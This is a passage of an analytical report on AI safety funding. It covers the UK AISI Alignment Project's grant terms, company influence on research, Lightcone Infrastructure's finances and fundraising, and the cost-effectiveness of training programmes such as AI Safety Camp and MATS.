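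The 101 shortlisted teams then had about a month to improve their plans and budgets with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by UK AISI. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the full applications, so they could not argue for projects they had helped shape. Sixty projects won grants, 59% of the shortlist but less than 8% of all applications. About 700 applicants failed at the first stage, before writing a full proposal.

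UK AISI had planned to decide by 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, though some recipients knew sooner.

### Who received the money

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* links to a list of recipients but does not give the number of awards that went to universities, small non-profits or individuals. It describes three projects in detail. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. The third project is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system designed to be safe from the start.

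UK AISI chose these three to show the range of the work, so they are poor evidence of the overall split. Another award went to three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. It pays for five full-time researchers for two years. The conditions favoured institutions like this one, which already employ researchers and can wait to be paid, so universities and research institutes probably won most of the 60 awards.

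Recipients may combine a grant with other money if they declare it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, had grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The first round may have used up the money. In February UK AISI said £27 million was available, but it later reported awarding more than £27 million in the first round alone, which would make the average award about £450,000.

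American public money is even harder for small groups to get. AI Forge, a joint programme of the research agencies DARPA and NSF, offers about $1.5 million for a year's work on topics such as AI control, but only US universities can apply.

### What recipients agree to

An Alignment Project grant pays for a stated piece of research, whereas general support lets a group change its plans when it learns something new. The research must address one of two questions from UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. Policy research can qualify if it bears on these questions.

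Recipients of UK AISI's own money sign a standard agreement that is typically not negotiable. They report their progress against milestones, usually speak to their research sponsor every month, and write a final report. If they cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Recipients own their results, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use them and may pass that licence on to others.

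Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the grant covers all eligible costs, but many costs are ineligible, including lobbying, staff training, setting up a legal entity, seeking more funding, and a reserve for unexpected costs. Applicants outside Britain must convert their costs into pounds at the exchange rate on the day they apply. UK AISI pays in pounds, so a group that spends dollars loses money if the pound then falls.

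The rules on overheads are less strict. A recipient can claim 20% of its labour costs without further paperwork, or submit its own calculation for review. The three researchers in the earlier example, whose salaries and payroll costs come to $324,000 a year, could claim $64,800 at the flat rate. That would cover their fiscal sponsor's fee of $25,200 and leave $39,600 for rent and administration. Under the 10% cap in Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), they could claim only $36,000. But Foresight, a non-profit, typically pays the grant in one lump sum.

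### Three months of runway

UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones. In exceptional cases it may make one payment in advance. In another of its schemes, recipients had to wait until the end of the project to be paid, and UK AISI moved to monthly payments partly to ease the strain on smaller organisations.

If the three researchers, who spend $32,100 a month, had had three months' money at the deadline on 10 September 2025, they would have run out around 10 December. By the latest dates in UK AISI's timetable, they would have heard the decision on 19 November, signed within a week and started the project by 10 December. They would then have had no money left and waited at least another month for the first payment.

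UK AISI checks applicants' finances and rejects those it considers unstable, which might rule out some small organisations. Its guidance sets no minimum reserve, so a group with enough money for three months cannot tell in advance whether it would pass.

Suppose the group still has $96,300 when the project starts and the grant covers all its spending. UK AISI pays for each month's work one month after that month ends. The table shows the group's cash at the end of each month, just before any payment arrives. In the last column, a missed milestone delays the payment for the second month's work by a month.

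| End of month | Every payment on time | One payment a month late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64,200 | $64,200 |
| 2 | $32,100 | $32,100 |
| 3 | $32,100 | $32,100 |
| 4 | $32,100 | $0 |

Three months' reserve is just enough to survive one late payment. A university could cover the gap from its own funds, and a host organisation with money to spare could do the same for a small team. The grant also covers only costs, so the group would end the project with roughly the reserves it had at the start, and it could not use the grant to pay for time spent looking for the next one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got through its change of direction on savings that it could not have built from a grant like this.

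Because the Alignment Project pays in arrears, its recipients are owed money for work they have already done, whereas the FTX Future Fund's grantees held money that a bankrupt estate might reclaim. A government department is a much safer debtor than a cryptocurrency exchange, but a small group may still struggle to cover two months' salaries while it waits to be paid.

### How company money can influence research

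AI companies can shape research by funding some topics and not others. The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems safer, which AI companies need. It would not fund a campaign to stop those companies, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute now runs. This may not reflect the companies' wishes, since governments rarely pay groups to lobby government. But if more of the field's money came with the same limits, researchers would have less reason to ask whether companies should build these systems at all.

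Companies can also influence researchers by controlling access to computing and models. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that computing for the fund would come from both AWS and Anthropic. A researcher who needs a company's computing or models may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it, even if nobody has asked for silence. The hope of further funding can have a similar effect. Recipients have little hope of more from the Alignment Project itself, since no second round is in prospect, but its corporate backers also hire researchers and pay for outside tests.

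Pooling the money weakens these pressures. UK AISI runs the selection, considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and has enough backers that no recipient has to depend on one company for its grant. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect which projects the fund chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, is helping to administer the company's grant.

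Pooling the money does not completely separate recipients from individual backers, though. Each backer may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, and any limits on publishing results depend partly on which backer funds the project. A recipient funded by UK AISI may therefore be freer to publish than one funded by another backer.

Two of the fund's expert advisers also have ties to its grantees or funders. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, received a grant, and Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, which helps fund the project. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, so an OpenAI board member has a say in what research the fund prioritises. That role is different from choosing recipients, and neither tie shows that anyone received special treatment.

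### Refusing company money or charging for the work

Astralis Foundation avoids these problems by not taking the money. According to Manifund, it accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. That would rule out most of the money in the Alignment Project. Astralis had still raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, with no dominant donor. It may have to turn down more money once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares. As Manifund describes it, the policy would still allow donations from outside investors, whose wealth may depend on the same AI companies.

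Groups that test AI models find it harder to stay independent of AI companies. METR, for example, turns down the companies' money but accepts free access to their models. Much of its research therefore still depends on the companies, which could prevent a test by withdrawing access. FAR.AI charges AI developers for consulting and has also taken a grant from the Frontier Model Forum's company-backed fund. Charging makes the price of its help explicit, but a customer who dislikes the results can go elsewhere next time. METR's rule gives stronger protection against financial pressure, but FAR.AI's approach can also work if consulting remains a small part of its income and it can afford to lose a customer.

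Paid testing can also give people a stake in the policies they recommend. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026) work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations, including new auditing rules for AI companies, could expand Irregular's market. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account but does not remove it. Coefficient Giving goes further than disclosure by giving away its own shares in AI companies.

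### Company schemes in 2026

Compute credits are the easiest thing for an AI company to give, but some small groups have little use for them. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 of credits on Tinker, its service for training models. The three researchers in the earlier example spend $3,000 a month on compute. If all their experiments could run on Tinker, the full $50,000 would last them more than 16 months and save them $36,000 in the first year. They would still need $27,000 a month for salaries and payroll costs.

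The company launched the scheme soon after releasing two models whose weights anyone can download, and many of the scheme's suggested topics would help make such releases safer. One is how to build safeguards that survive further training by users. But the scheme also invites research on the worst harm a released model could do, which might produce results the company would not welcome. It also accepts topics outside its list.

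Mercor, which supplies human experts to companies training AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. The fund can pay for researchers' time, model access, conferences and the experts on Mercor's platform. Applicants must be in the United States or Britain, and the money goes to their institution, so independent researchers need an institution to host them. Small start-ups can apply unless they sell AI training data, a rule that excludes some of Mercor's competitors.

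In October the chipmaker Nvidia made a much larger pledge, of computing "valued at $250 million" over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about seven times the Alignment Project's whole pool, but it cannot be used to pay salaries either.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which did give cash, appears to be winding down. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, and an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund, which removed a layer of separation between the companies and the recipients. The Forum named its latest recipients in December 2025 and had named no more by November 2026. It plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

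## Lightcone Infrastructure: paying for shared websites, venues and tools

Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity in Berkeley, California, provides websites, meeting places and software that many researchers share. Research grants like the Alignment Project's do not pay for these. Lightcone has about seven core staff. In December 2025 it told donors that it had less than a month's money in the bank and would probably shut down if it could not raise $1.4 million for the next year. Seven months later it launched Lightcone Commons, whose first round gave other groups about $45 million.

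### What it runs and who uses it

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a public forum where much of the discussion about AI risk takes place, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. Google Analytics counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025, though Lightcone warns that visits by AI agents have made such counts less reliable. Lightcone estimates that the site has only 3,000 to 30,000 active users by the standards of social networks.

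Lighthaven is a former hotel in Berkeley with about 30,000 square feet of space. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, it hosted more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Outside organisations ran almost all of them. The biggest client in 2025 was the training programme MATS, which booked it for five months in total. Lightcone's own events included a conference for bloggers that drew over 600 people, and a residency where 41 writers each published a post every day for a month.

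Lightcone also helped build the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that funders had used this software to distribute more than $100 million before the new platform opened. Part of that went through Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran in 2023 with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants recommended $9.62 million.

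Lightcone provides some smaller services to particular groups. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and another for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's book. It also acts as fiscal sponsor to a few projects, mostly without charging a fee.

### The venue's accounts

Lightcone paid $16.5 million for the hotel and spent about $6 million renovating it, according to its late 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. It owes $1 million a year in interest on the property. FTX gave no money directly for the campus but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, originally expected donors to cover a loss of about $1 million a year.

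| Lighthaven ($m) | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Event income | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| **Shortfall** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0** | **0.4** |

Event income beat the forecast in both years, but running costs exceeded their forecast by at least as much. A busier venue needs more staff and upkeep, so extra bookings improved the balance by less than the income they brought in. About $300,000 of the 2025 cost was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and a refund would cut that year's shortfall to around $100,000.

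Lightcone's other work, including LessWrong, used $1.7 million of donations in 2025. Donors also covered $1 million of interest that Lightcone had postponed from 2024, which brought their total to $3.1 million. Events paid for about 60% of the year's spending, excluding the postponed interest.

### How it lost most of its funders

In 2022 Lightcone's three main backers were Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After FTX collapsed, its estate sued Lightcone to recover its grants. Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received, and spent another 15% of the FTX money on legal fees.

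Tallinn and the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds provided the $1.7 million, partly as an advance. Tallinn pays only half of what the fund's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld a total of $1.29 million. The fund's conflict-of-interest rules also hurt Lightcone, because about half of the evaluators have typically been too close to its staff to recommend it.

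Open Philanthropy began to withdraw its funding from Lightcone before its main donors stopped funding rationalist community building in 2024. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in funding over two years, mostly for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. It describes $370,000 of this as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other activities.

Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had lost five-sixths of its 2022 funding, counting the money Tallinn was holding back. It cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, also large donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave $1 million each in 2023 to help it through the shortfall. The newer grant programmes from governments and AI companies helped little because they fund research itself.

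### Two public appeals

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the bank | About $200,000 | Less than a month's spending |
| Needed for the next year | $3 million | $2 million, or $1.4 million to survive |
| Hoped for | $3 million | $3 million |
| Raised | Just over $2 million | At least $1.46 million by June 2026 |

Lightcone's 2024 fundraising target was high because two years' interest fell due within twelve months. After the appeal, Lightcone was still almost $1 million short and prepared to borrow against a building it owned next door. Money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 made the loan unnecessary.

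For the next appeal, Lightcone applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for a match of 25 cents per dollar. It got 12.5 cents because of its debt to Tallinn. Its donation page showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, $57,000 above the survival threshold, though the page may not have counted gifts made by other routes.

### Readers who do not have to pay

Anyone can read LessWrong for free, and donors see the same site as everyone else. Habryka calculated that advertising on 20 million page views a year would earn about $40,000, while the forum costs more than $1 million. If active users split $1 million equally, each would owe between $33 and $333 a year, depending on which end of Lightcone's estimate of their number is right. Many could afford that, but Lightcone has no way to make them pay.

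Lightcone asks users of its forum to treat a gift as their fair share of the cost. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave $3,000 in response to the 2024 appeal. He chose an amount that would keep the forum reasonably funded if all its users followed a similar policy. He thought money beyond the $3 million Lightcone needed would probably do more good elsewhere.

Lightcone also offers rewards to donors. A gift of $1,000 earns a T-shirt, $2,000 a plaque on the campus and $20,000 a room or other structure with the donor's name on it. One donor gave $150,000 and had a garden named in return. These rewards may encourage people who already want to give, but most users can still let others pay.

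### An effect that is hard to trace

LessWrong's effect on AI safety research is hard to measure, because a researcher who learned about the field there may publish useful work only years later, after many other influences. The best evidence that the forum matters comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy. In 2020 it asked about 200 people whose work it considered promising what had helped them. It weighted the answers by the expected value of each person's work, then calculated each project's cost per point. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. A mathematics camp called SPARC cost only $9 per point, but it relied heavily on volunteers whose time the calculation left out.

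Around 350 people answered the second survey, in 2023. When respondents named their most important influences, LessWrong and Lightcone's other work received 55 mentions, not counting Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. 80,000 Hours received 125, with a much larger budget. Habryka estimated that Lightcone did slightly better per dollar, though he called the calculation an abuse of numbers.

Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety but pointed out two limitations of the surveys. They reached people who had gone on to do work that Open Philanthropy liked, so they provide little evidence about anyone the forum harmed or put off. They also measure what past spending achieved, which may be a poor guide to what more funding would achieve. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, so extra money for staff may add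 less there than at other organisations.

In its 2025 appeal, Lightcone said that staff at its former funders still considered it highly cost-effective. Rose's own view is more cautious than this account. Rose called Lightcone a reasonable candidate for donations from readers who shared its goals, but did not know whether Open Philanthropy would have renewed Lightcone's grants had the donors allowed it to.

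Estimates of the value of the *AI 2027* website vary widely with the method used. The site had 10 million page views in 2025. Habryka estimated that buying that many visits through advertisements would have cost about $20 million, while selling advertisements on the site would have earned about $20,000. Lightcone claimed 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact, but the *AI 2027* team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%.

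### Costs that do not shrink

Lightcone could not cut its spending in a bad year as easily as the Long-Term Future Fund, which could make fewer grants. It had to pay its interest in full, and missing a payment would have brought it close to bankruptcy. In late 2024 Habryka calculated that even dismissing all of Lightcone's specialised software engineers and a third of its core staff would cut spending by at most 20%.

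This makes its fundraising closer to all-or-nothing than most groups'. Lightcone planned to start selling the campus and find another home for LessWrong's content if it raised only $1 million in 2025. The first $1 million would have bought little lasting benefit without the next $400,000, so a cautious donor had reason to wait and see what others gave.

### Charging for events

Events are the part of Lightcone's work most like an ordinary business. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* lists prices of about $100 to $250 per person per day, with lower prices for projects Lightcone considers good for the world.

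Lightcone priced events differently for organisations it already knew. It asked the organiser for the most they would pay, estimated its own cost of hosting the event, and charged the amount halfway between. For example, if hosting cost $40,000 and the organiser would pay up to $80,000, the price would be $60,000.

On average, organisers valued an event at about twice the cost of hosting it, as in this example. At that ratio, a third of the price is left for interest and other fixed costs. If every booking in 2025 had followed this pattern, $3.2 million of event income would have left just under $1.1 million, barely enough for the interest alone.

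One reader thought the rule was too generous for an organisation close to bankruptcy, since regular clients would lose the whole benefit if the venue closed. Charging them their maximum would have brought in about $1.1 million more on the same assumptions, turning the 2025 shortfall into a surplus. But organisers report their own maximum, and they would have a stronger reason to understate it if they were charged all of it. Some also depend on grants, so higher prices would partly move the cost from Lightcone's donors to theirs.

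Earned income can also depend on one customer. MATS paid about $1.2 million for its 2025 bookings, more than a third of the venue's event income, then decided to move its summer programme to its own space. Lightcone had expected strong growth in 2026 but lowered its forecast to an increase of only $100,000 to $200,000. It thought the loss might help in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other client.

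### Charging for grants

Building grant software used to cost Lightcone money. Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran, and the funders he did approach were less interested in paying for such software than for his other projects. Lightcone now earns a fee on other people's grants through Lightcone Commons.

On a $45 million round, the standard 3% platform fee comes to $1.35 million, about two-thirds of what Lightcone needed in donations for 2026. The actual sum will be lower, because some funders pay a reduced fee or none. The fee must also cover software, legal checks and sending out grants. Even so, two or three rounds of this size a year could make Lightcone much less dependent on public appeals.

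The fee also brings in money from people who would not donate to Lightcone. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation no longer funds Lightcone, but Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million to other groups through the first round. At the standard rate, Lightcone would earn $150,000 in fees.

This income depends on how much funders give, and they can leave after any round. In December 2025 Habryka put the chance of Anthropic going public in 2026 at about 35%, and wanted to build a system to handle the donations that would follow. But he acknowledged that Lightcone's fairly adversarial stance towards AI companies made it poorly suited to distributing all of that money.

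### Objections to the venue and the community

Some donors want to support one of Lightcone's services without paying for the others. One reader of the 2024 appeal called LessWrong a clear success but doubted that more features would improve it. Another saw more value in Lighthaven and feared that LessWrong encouraged groupthink and drew writers away from independent blogs. That reader wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations.

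Habryka replied to the first reader that Lightcone could not usefully separate the money by project, because the same people work on everything and the interest payments are fixed. He also expected LessWrong to die within three or four years if development slowed sharply. An earlier version of the site had declined while volunteers only kept it running, partly because nobody adapted it for mobile phones. The reader became more optimistic about paying for improvements.

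Habryka explains why a split would save little, but a donor who cares only about the forum must still share the venue's risks. In 2025, 45% of the donations Lightcone used went to Lighthaven, including the postponed interest. That share should fall sharply in 2026, when Lightcone has only one year's interest to pay.

Habryka said the venue cost more per square foot to run than a cheap hotel but much less than a dedicated conference centre. Another reader questioned the pay of the six core staff, which averaged about $230,000 each, and suggested halving it. Lightcone aims to pay around 70% of what its staff could earn in industry.

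Lightcone's ties to the rationalist community also limit who will support it or be publicly associated with it. In 2025 it built a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. The report's team paid the market rate, then asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer that the team did not endorse its other activities or philosophical views. One donor who gave $10,000 worried that powerful people might take AI risk less seriously if they associated it with "nerdy weirdos" instead of respected professors.

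Habryka wrote in 2024 that the community's bad effects might be as large as its good ones, and he counted reducing the bad effects among Lightcone's achievements. He attributes the loss of institutional funding mainly to donors' concern for their reputations. That fits Rose's account of why Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone, but a donor can reasonably consider damage to the field's reputation a real harm.

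### One organisation in several roles

An AI safety group might publish on LessWrong, rent rooms at Lighthaven, hire Lightcone to build its website and apply for money through Lightcone Commons. Together, these services give Lightcone's small staff influence over how people hear about the group, where it meets and who funds it. Lightcone also competes with the group for donations.

LessWrong is one of the main places where people debate grants, and Lightcone controls its moderation and front page. Lightcone usually keeps organisations' announcements off the front page, and did the same with its own launch post for the grant platform. But it made an exception for its fundraising, and planned to show the progress of its 2024 appeal there until the New Year.

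According to *Lightcone Commons*, Lightcone's staff read applications on the grant platform before the evaluators do and rate each from one to five stars. A reader asked how much the staff's criteria would affect where money went. Evaluators can ignore the ratings, but nobody can read thousands of applications closely, so few evaluators may look at those with low ratings.

Lightcone's main reply is that funders decide who gets money, directly or through evaluators they trust, and that nobody can veto their choices. It describes its services as "opinionatedly neutral". Its fee is the same whichever project is funded, so it has no direct financial reason to favour one applicant, but it does have a reason to want funders to give more money and to keep large funders happy.

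Lightcone's rules on its own funding have been less consistent. In 2024 Habryka said Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund or the EA Infrastructure Fund, because he helped manage the first and both belonged to the same organisation. The following year Lightcone accepted a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund while he still helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund. Different people ran the two funds, so this does not show that he influenced the decision. The grant platform lets evaluators recommend any organisation, apparently including Lightcone itself.

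Mikhail Samin advises against donating to Lightcone. He accuses Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals and says that some past donors regret their gifts. Lightcone reprinted this criticism in its 2025 appeal on its own forum, which is some evidence that it tolerates critics, but weaker evidence that applicants would criticise it freely while waiting for a grant.

Lightcone plans to publish the platform's code so that others can run their own copies. A rival could then offer the same method without also running a forum and a venue, but it would still have to attract its own funders, evaluators and applicants.

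## Individual researchers or shared infrastructure: comparing the two uses of money

A donor who gives Lightcone $150,000 could instead employ an AI safety researcher for about a year. The donor could read the researcher's work, whereas Lightcone would help hundreds of people a little, and nobody could say exactly how much. Which is better depends largely on whether the field is short of money, people, or ways to make people more productive.

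### The case for paying individuals

Independent researchers are cheap to fund. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* puts the cost of supporting one at about $80,000 a year, calculated from the Long-Term Future Fund's database, compared with $128,400 per researcher in the earlier example of a three-person group. Someone working alone also has no lease or payroll to manage and can drop a failing idea within a day, whereas Lightcone has to pay interest on its campus even if a better use for the money appears.

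Funding individuals can also support a wider range of ideas, since ten people working separately may pursue ten different ideas, while a ten-person organisation usually pursues one or two. An appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stressed its support for "weirder" projects and for researchers outside the major labs, and presented its money as a counterweight to the influence of AI companies. For example, the LTFF made grants to Alex Turner, whose line of research one of its managers doubted.

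EA Funds says that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small. It expects most such grants to achieve little, so the case for them depends on a few great successes.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more sceptical of independent work. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he calls it "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". He thinks people are more productive in teams, and that many strongly prefer the regular environment of an organisation, even a new one. Someone working alone may have no mentor and no colleague to point out a mistake. They may also spend part of each year applying for the next year's funding.

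### The case for shared services

Hobbhahn proposes starting more organisations, but shared services can provide some of the same benefits for less money. Researchers can find mentors through fellowships, colleagues in shared offices, and critics on forums. Training programmes also find people funders hadn't heard of.

Arb Research describes a field's output as the product of four things: the number of researchers, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number of researchers can grow without limit, so Arb considers recruitment one of the most important ways to help a field in the long run, though this assumes that somebody will pay the recruits.

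A successful service can become a gatekeeper. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made roughly 120 offers. An AI model screened out weak applications and scored the rest. On the track for experimental research, the scoring formula multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.6 if their experience was only distantly related to their intended work. A physicist with 90 points for research would drop to 54, behind someone with 60 points and directly relevant experience. This may be a sensible way to choose people for a 12-week programme, but if other programmes and employers prefer the same backgrounds, or treat a place at MATS as a mark of quality, they may all reject the physicist too.

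Training can make research more uniform in this way, but it doesn't have to. AI Safety Camp, an online programme for newcomers, argues that it brings in a wider range of ideas by recruiting lawyers, hardware designers, and people in countries such as India.

Services can also continue after they stop being useful, because their staff want to keep their jobs and their users are accustomed to them. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it when other funders could do much of its work, but they had main jobs elsewhere. The full-time staff of a venue or a training programme would find it harder to close their own organisation.

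### A break-even rule

Suppose a service costs *F* dollars a year. It serves *n* researchers who each cost *c* dollars a year, and it raises their output by a fraction *e*. The service adds as much work as *n* × *e* extra researchers would, while the same money could pay for *F* ÷ *c* extra researchers. The service is therefore the better use of the money if

*n* × *c* × *e* > *F*

With 600 researchers at $150,000 each and a gain of 2%, the left side is $1.8 million, so a donor should choose the service over more researchers if it costs less than that. The table shows how the answer changes with *e*.

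| Gain in output | Equivalent time per researcher, in a 2,000-hour year | Equivalent number of extra researchers | Most the service is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 hours | 3 | $450,000 |
| 1% | 20 hours | 6 | $900,000 |
| 2% | 40 hours | 12 | $1.8 million |
| 5% | 100 hours | 30 | $4.5 million |
| 10% | 200 hours | 60 | $9 million |

If Lightcone's only value came from serving these 600 researchers, it would have to raise their output by 2.2% to justify the $2 million it wanted in donations for 2026. Justifying the $1.4 million it needed to survive would take a 1.6% increase, and nobody can measure research output precisely enough to detect either change.

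Nobody has measured *e* well for any of these services. Open Philanthropy's surveys asked people what had influenced their careers, not how much more they produce each year. Gifts from users are not much better evidence, since a user may give a fair share of the costs, as Ryan Greenblatt did, without estimating any gain in output.

Even a good estimate would need some adjustments. A researcher who saves two weeks thanks to a conference but spends one week there gains only one week. If a forum closed, its users would move their discussions elsewhere, so *e* should count only what they would lose by moving. This second adjustment makes an established service look less valuable than its traffic suggests.

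Other adjustments depend on whom the donor would hire instead. The best candidates may already have jobs, so the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. If that researcher would be 70% as productive, a service costing $1.8 million needs to raise output by 1.4%. But if the donor can hire capable people at Arb's figure of $80,000, a 2% gain for 600 such people is worth only $960,000.

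The rule works for forums, venues and software. A training programme mainly adds researchers, so the better measure is the cost per researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field.

### AI Safety Camp

Arb Research tried to estimate that cost for AI Safety Camp around the time of the camp's ninth edition. The camp groups newcomers into teams that work on a project for a few months under a research lead. Arb looked up what 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps had published before and after attending. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety only after attending, not counting work from their camp project. Arb then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

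Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps. Of the 24 who replied, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of those who did not reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

| Share of 100 participants who become new researchers | Cost of each if the camp spends $60,000 | Cost of each if the camp spends $300,000 |
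|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

Arb gave $12,000 to $30,000 as its main range. The last row applies Arb's most cautious survey rate to the same budgets. Arb tentatively concluded that recruiting people this way was slightly better than funding a typical project, but warned that the conclusion depends heavily on one's views about AI safety.

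The camp attracts people who already care about AI safety, and some of the eight might have joined the field without it. Arb had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so it could only judge from the eight's histories. It did not assess the quality of the research, and a single publication was enough to count. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it for Arb, disclose that Arb's two directors had attended the camp.

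The estimate is also old. The people Arb tracked joined the camp when there were fewer other ways into AI safety. Today more participants could probably find another programme, so a smaller share would need the camp.

AI Safety Camp has survived on little money. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. The camp asked for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of the twelfth, or up to $180,000 to plan further ahead. Another appeal in 2026, on the donation site Every.org, had raised about $20,000 of a $110,000 goal, and donors there can now choose which kind of project to support. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists 29 November as the deadline for applications to join a team in the twelfth edition.

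### MATS

MATS is the largest training programme of this kind. Fellows work full-time with a mentor for 12 weeks, and some stay for a further 6 to 12 months. In late 2025 Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. By mid-2026, MATS had supported more than 500 researchers, who had contributed to over 200 papers. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security and that 10% have helped found organisations or teams in the field.

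The cost may have risen since. In the autumn 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. This comes to about $39,000 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. Unless many fellows leave much of the computing budget unspent, $40,800 is now too low.

A past participant commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* guessed that the camp achieved less than MATS but was about 50 times cheaper. That cost ratio looks about right. If the twelfth camp spends $126,000 on 150 people, it will cost $840 per person, about one forty-ninth of the MATS figure.

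It is much harder to say what MATS achieves for its money. It accepts about one applicant in 18, and those it picks are already among the likeliest to succeed. The 80% figure therefore describes who its alumni are as well as what MATS did for them. Suppose MATS knew how many of them would have worked on AI safety anyway:

| Fellows who would have joined the field anyway | Additional researchers per 100 fellows | Cost per additional researcher |
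|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $408,000 |

These figures don't count how much MATS improves researchers who would have joined the field anyway, which may be its main benefit. They also leave out the time of about 100 mentors per cohort, many of them senior researchers with other work to do.

MATS asked its alumni what had helped them, and 123 replied. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 responses. Thirty people mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills increase what the field can do. A stronger CV or a reference may help an employer choose well, but it may also just move a job from one capable applicant to another. The survey may also overstate the benefits, because satisfied and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

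Admitting some people by lottery would give a better answer, and Kidd has discussed the idea with EA Forum readers. For example, MATS could find 240 applicants of about equal promise and draw 120 of them at random. If 80% of the fellows but only 60% of those not drawn later worked on AI safety, the gap would be unlikely to be due to luck. A gap of ten percentage points would be less convincing, so MATS might need to repeat the lottery for several cohorts. It would also have to turn away some applicants its mentors would rather have chosen.

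### Funding people in biomedicine

Economists have studied a related choice in biomedicine, where funders can back a scientist or a specific project. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding American scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports selected scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects and reviews them sooner.

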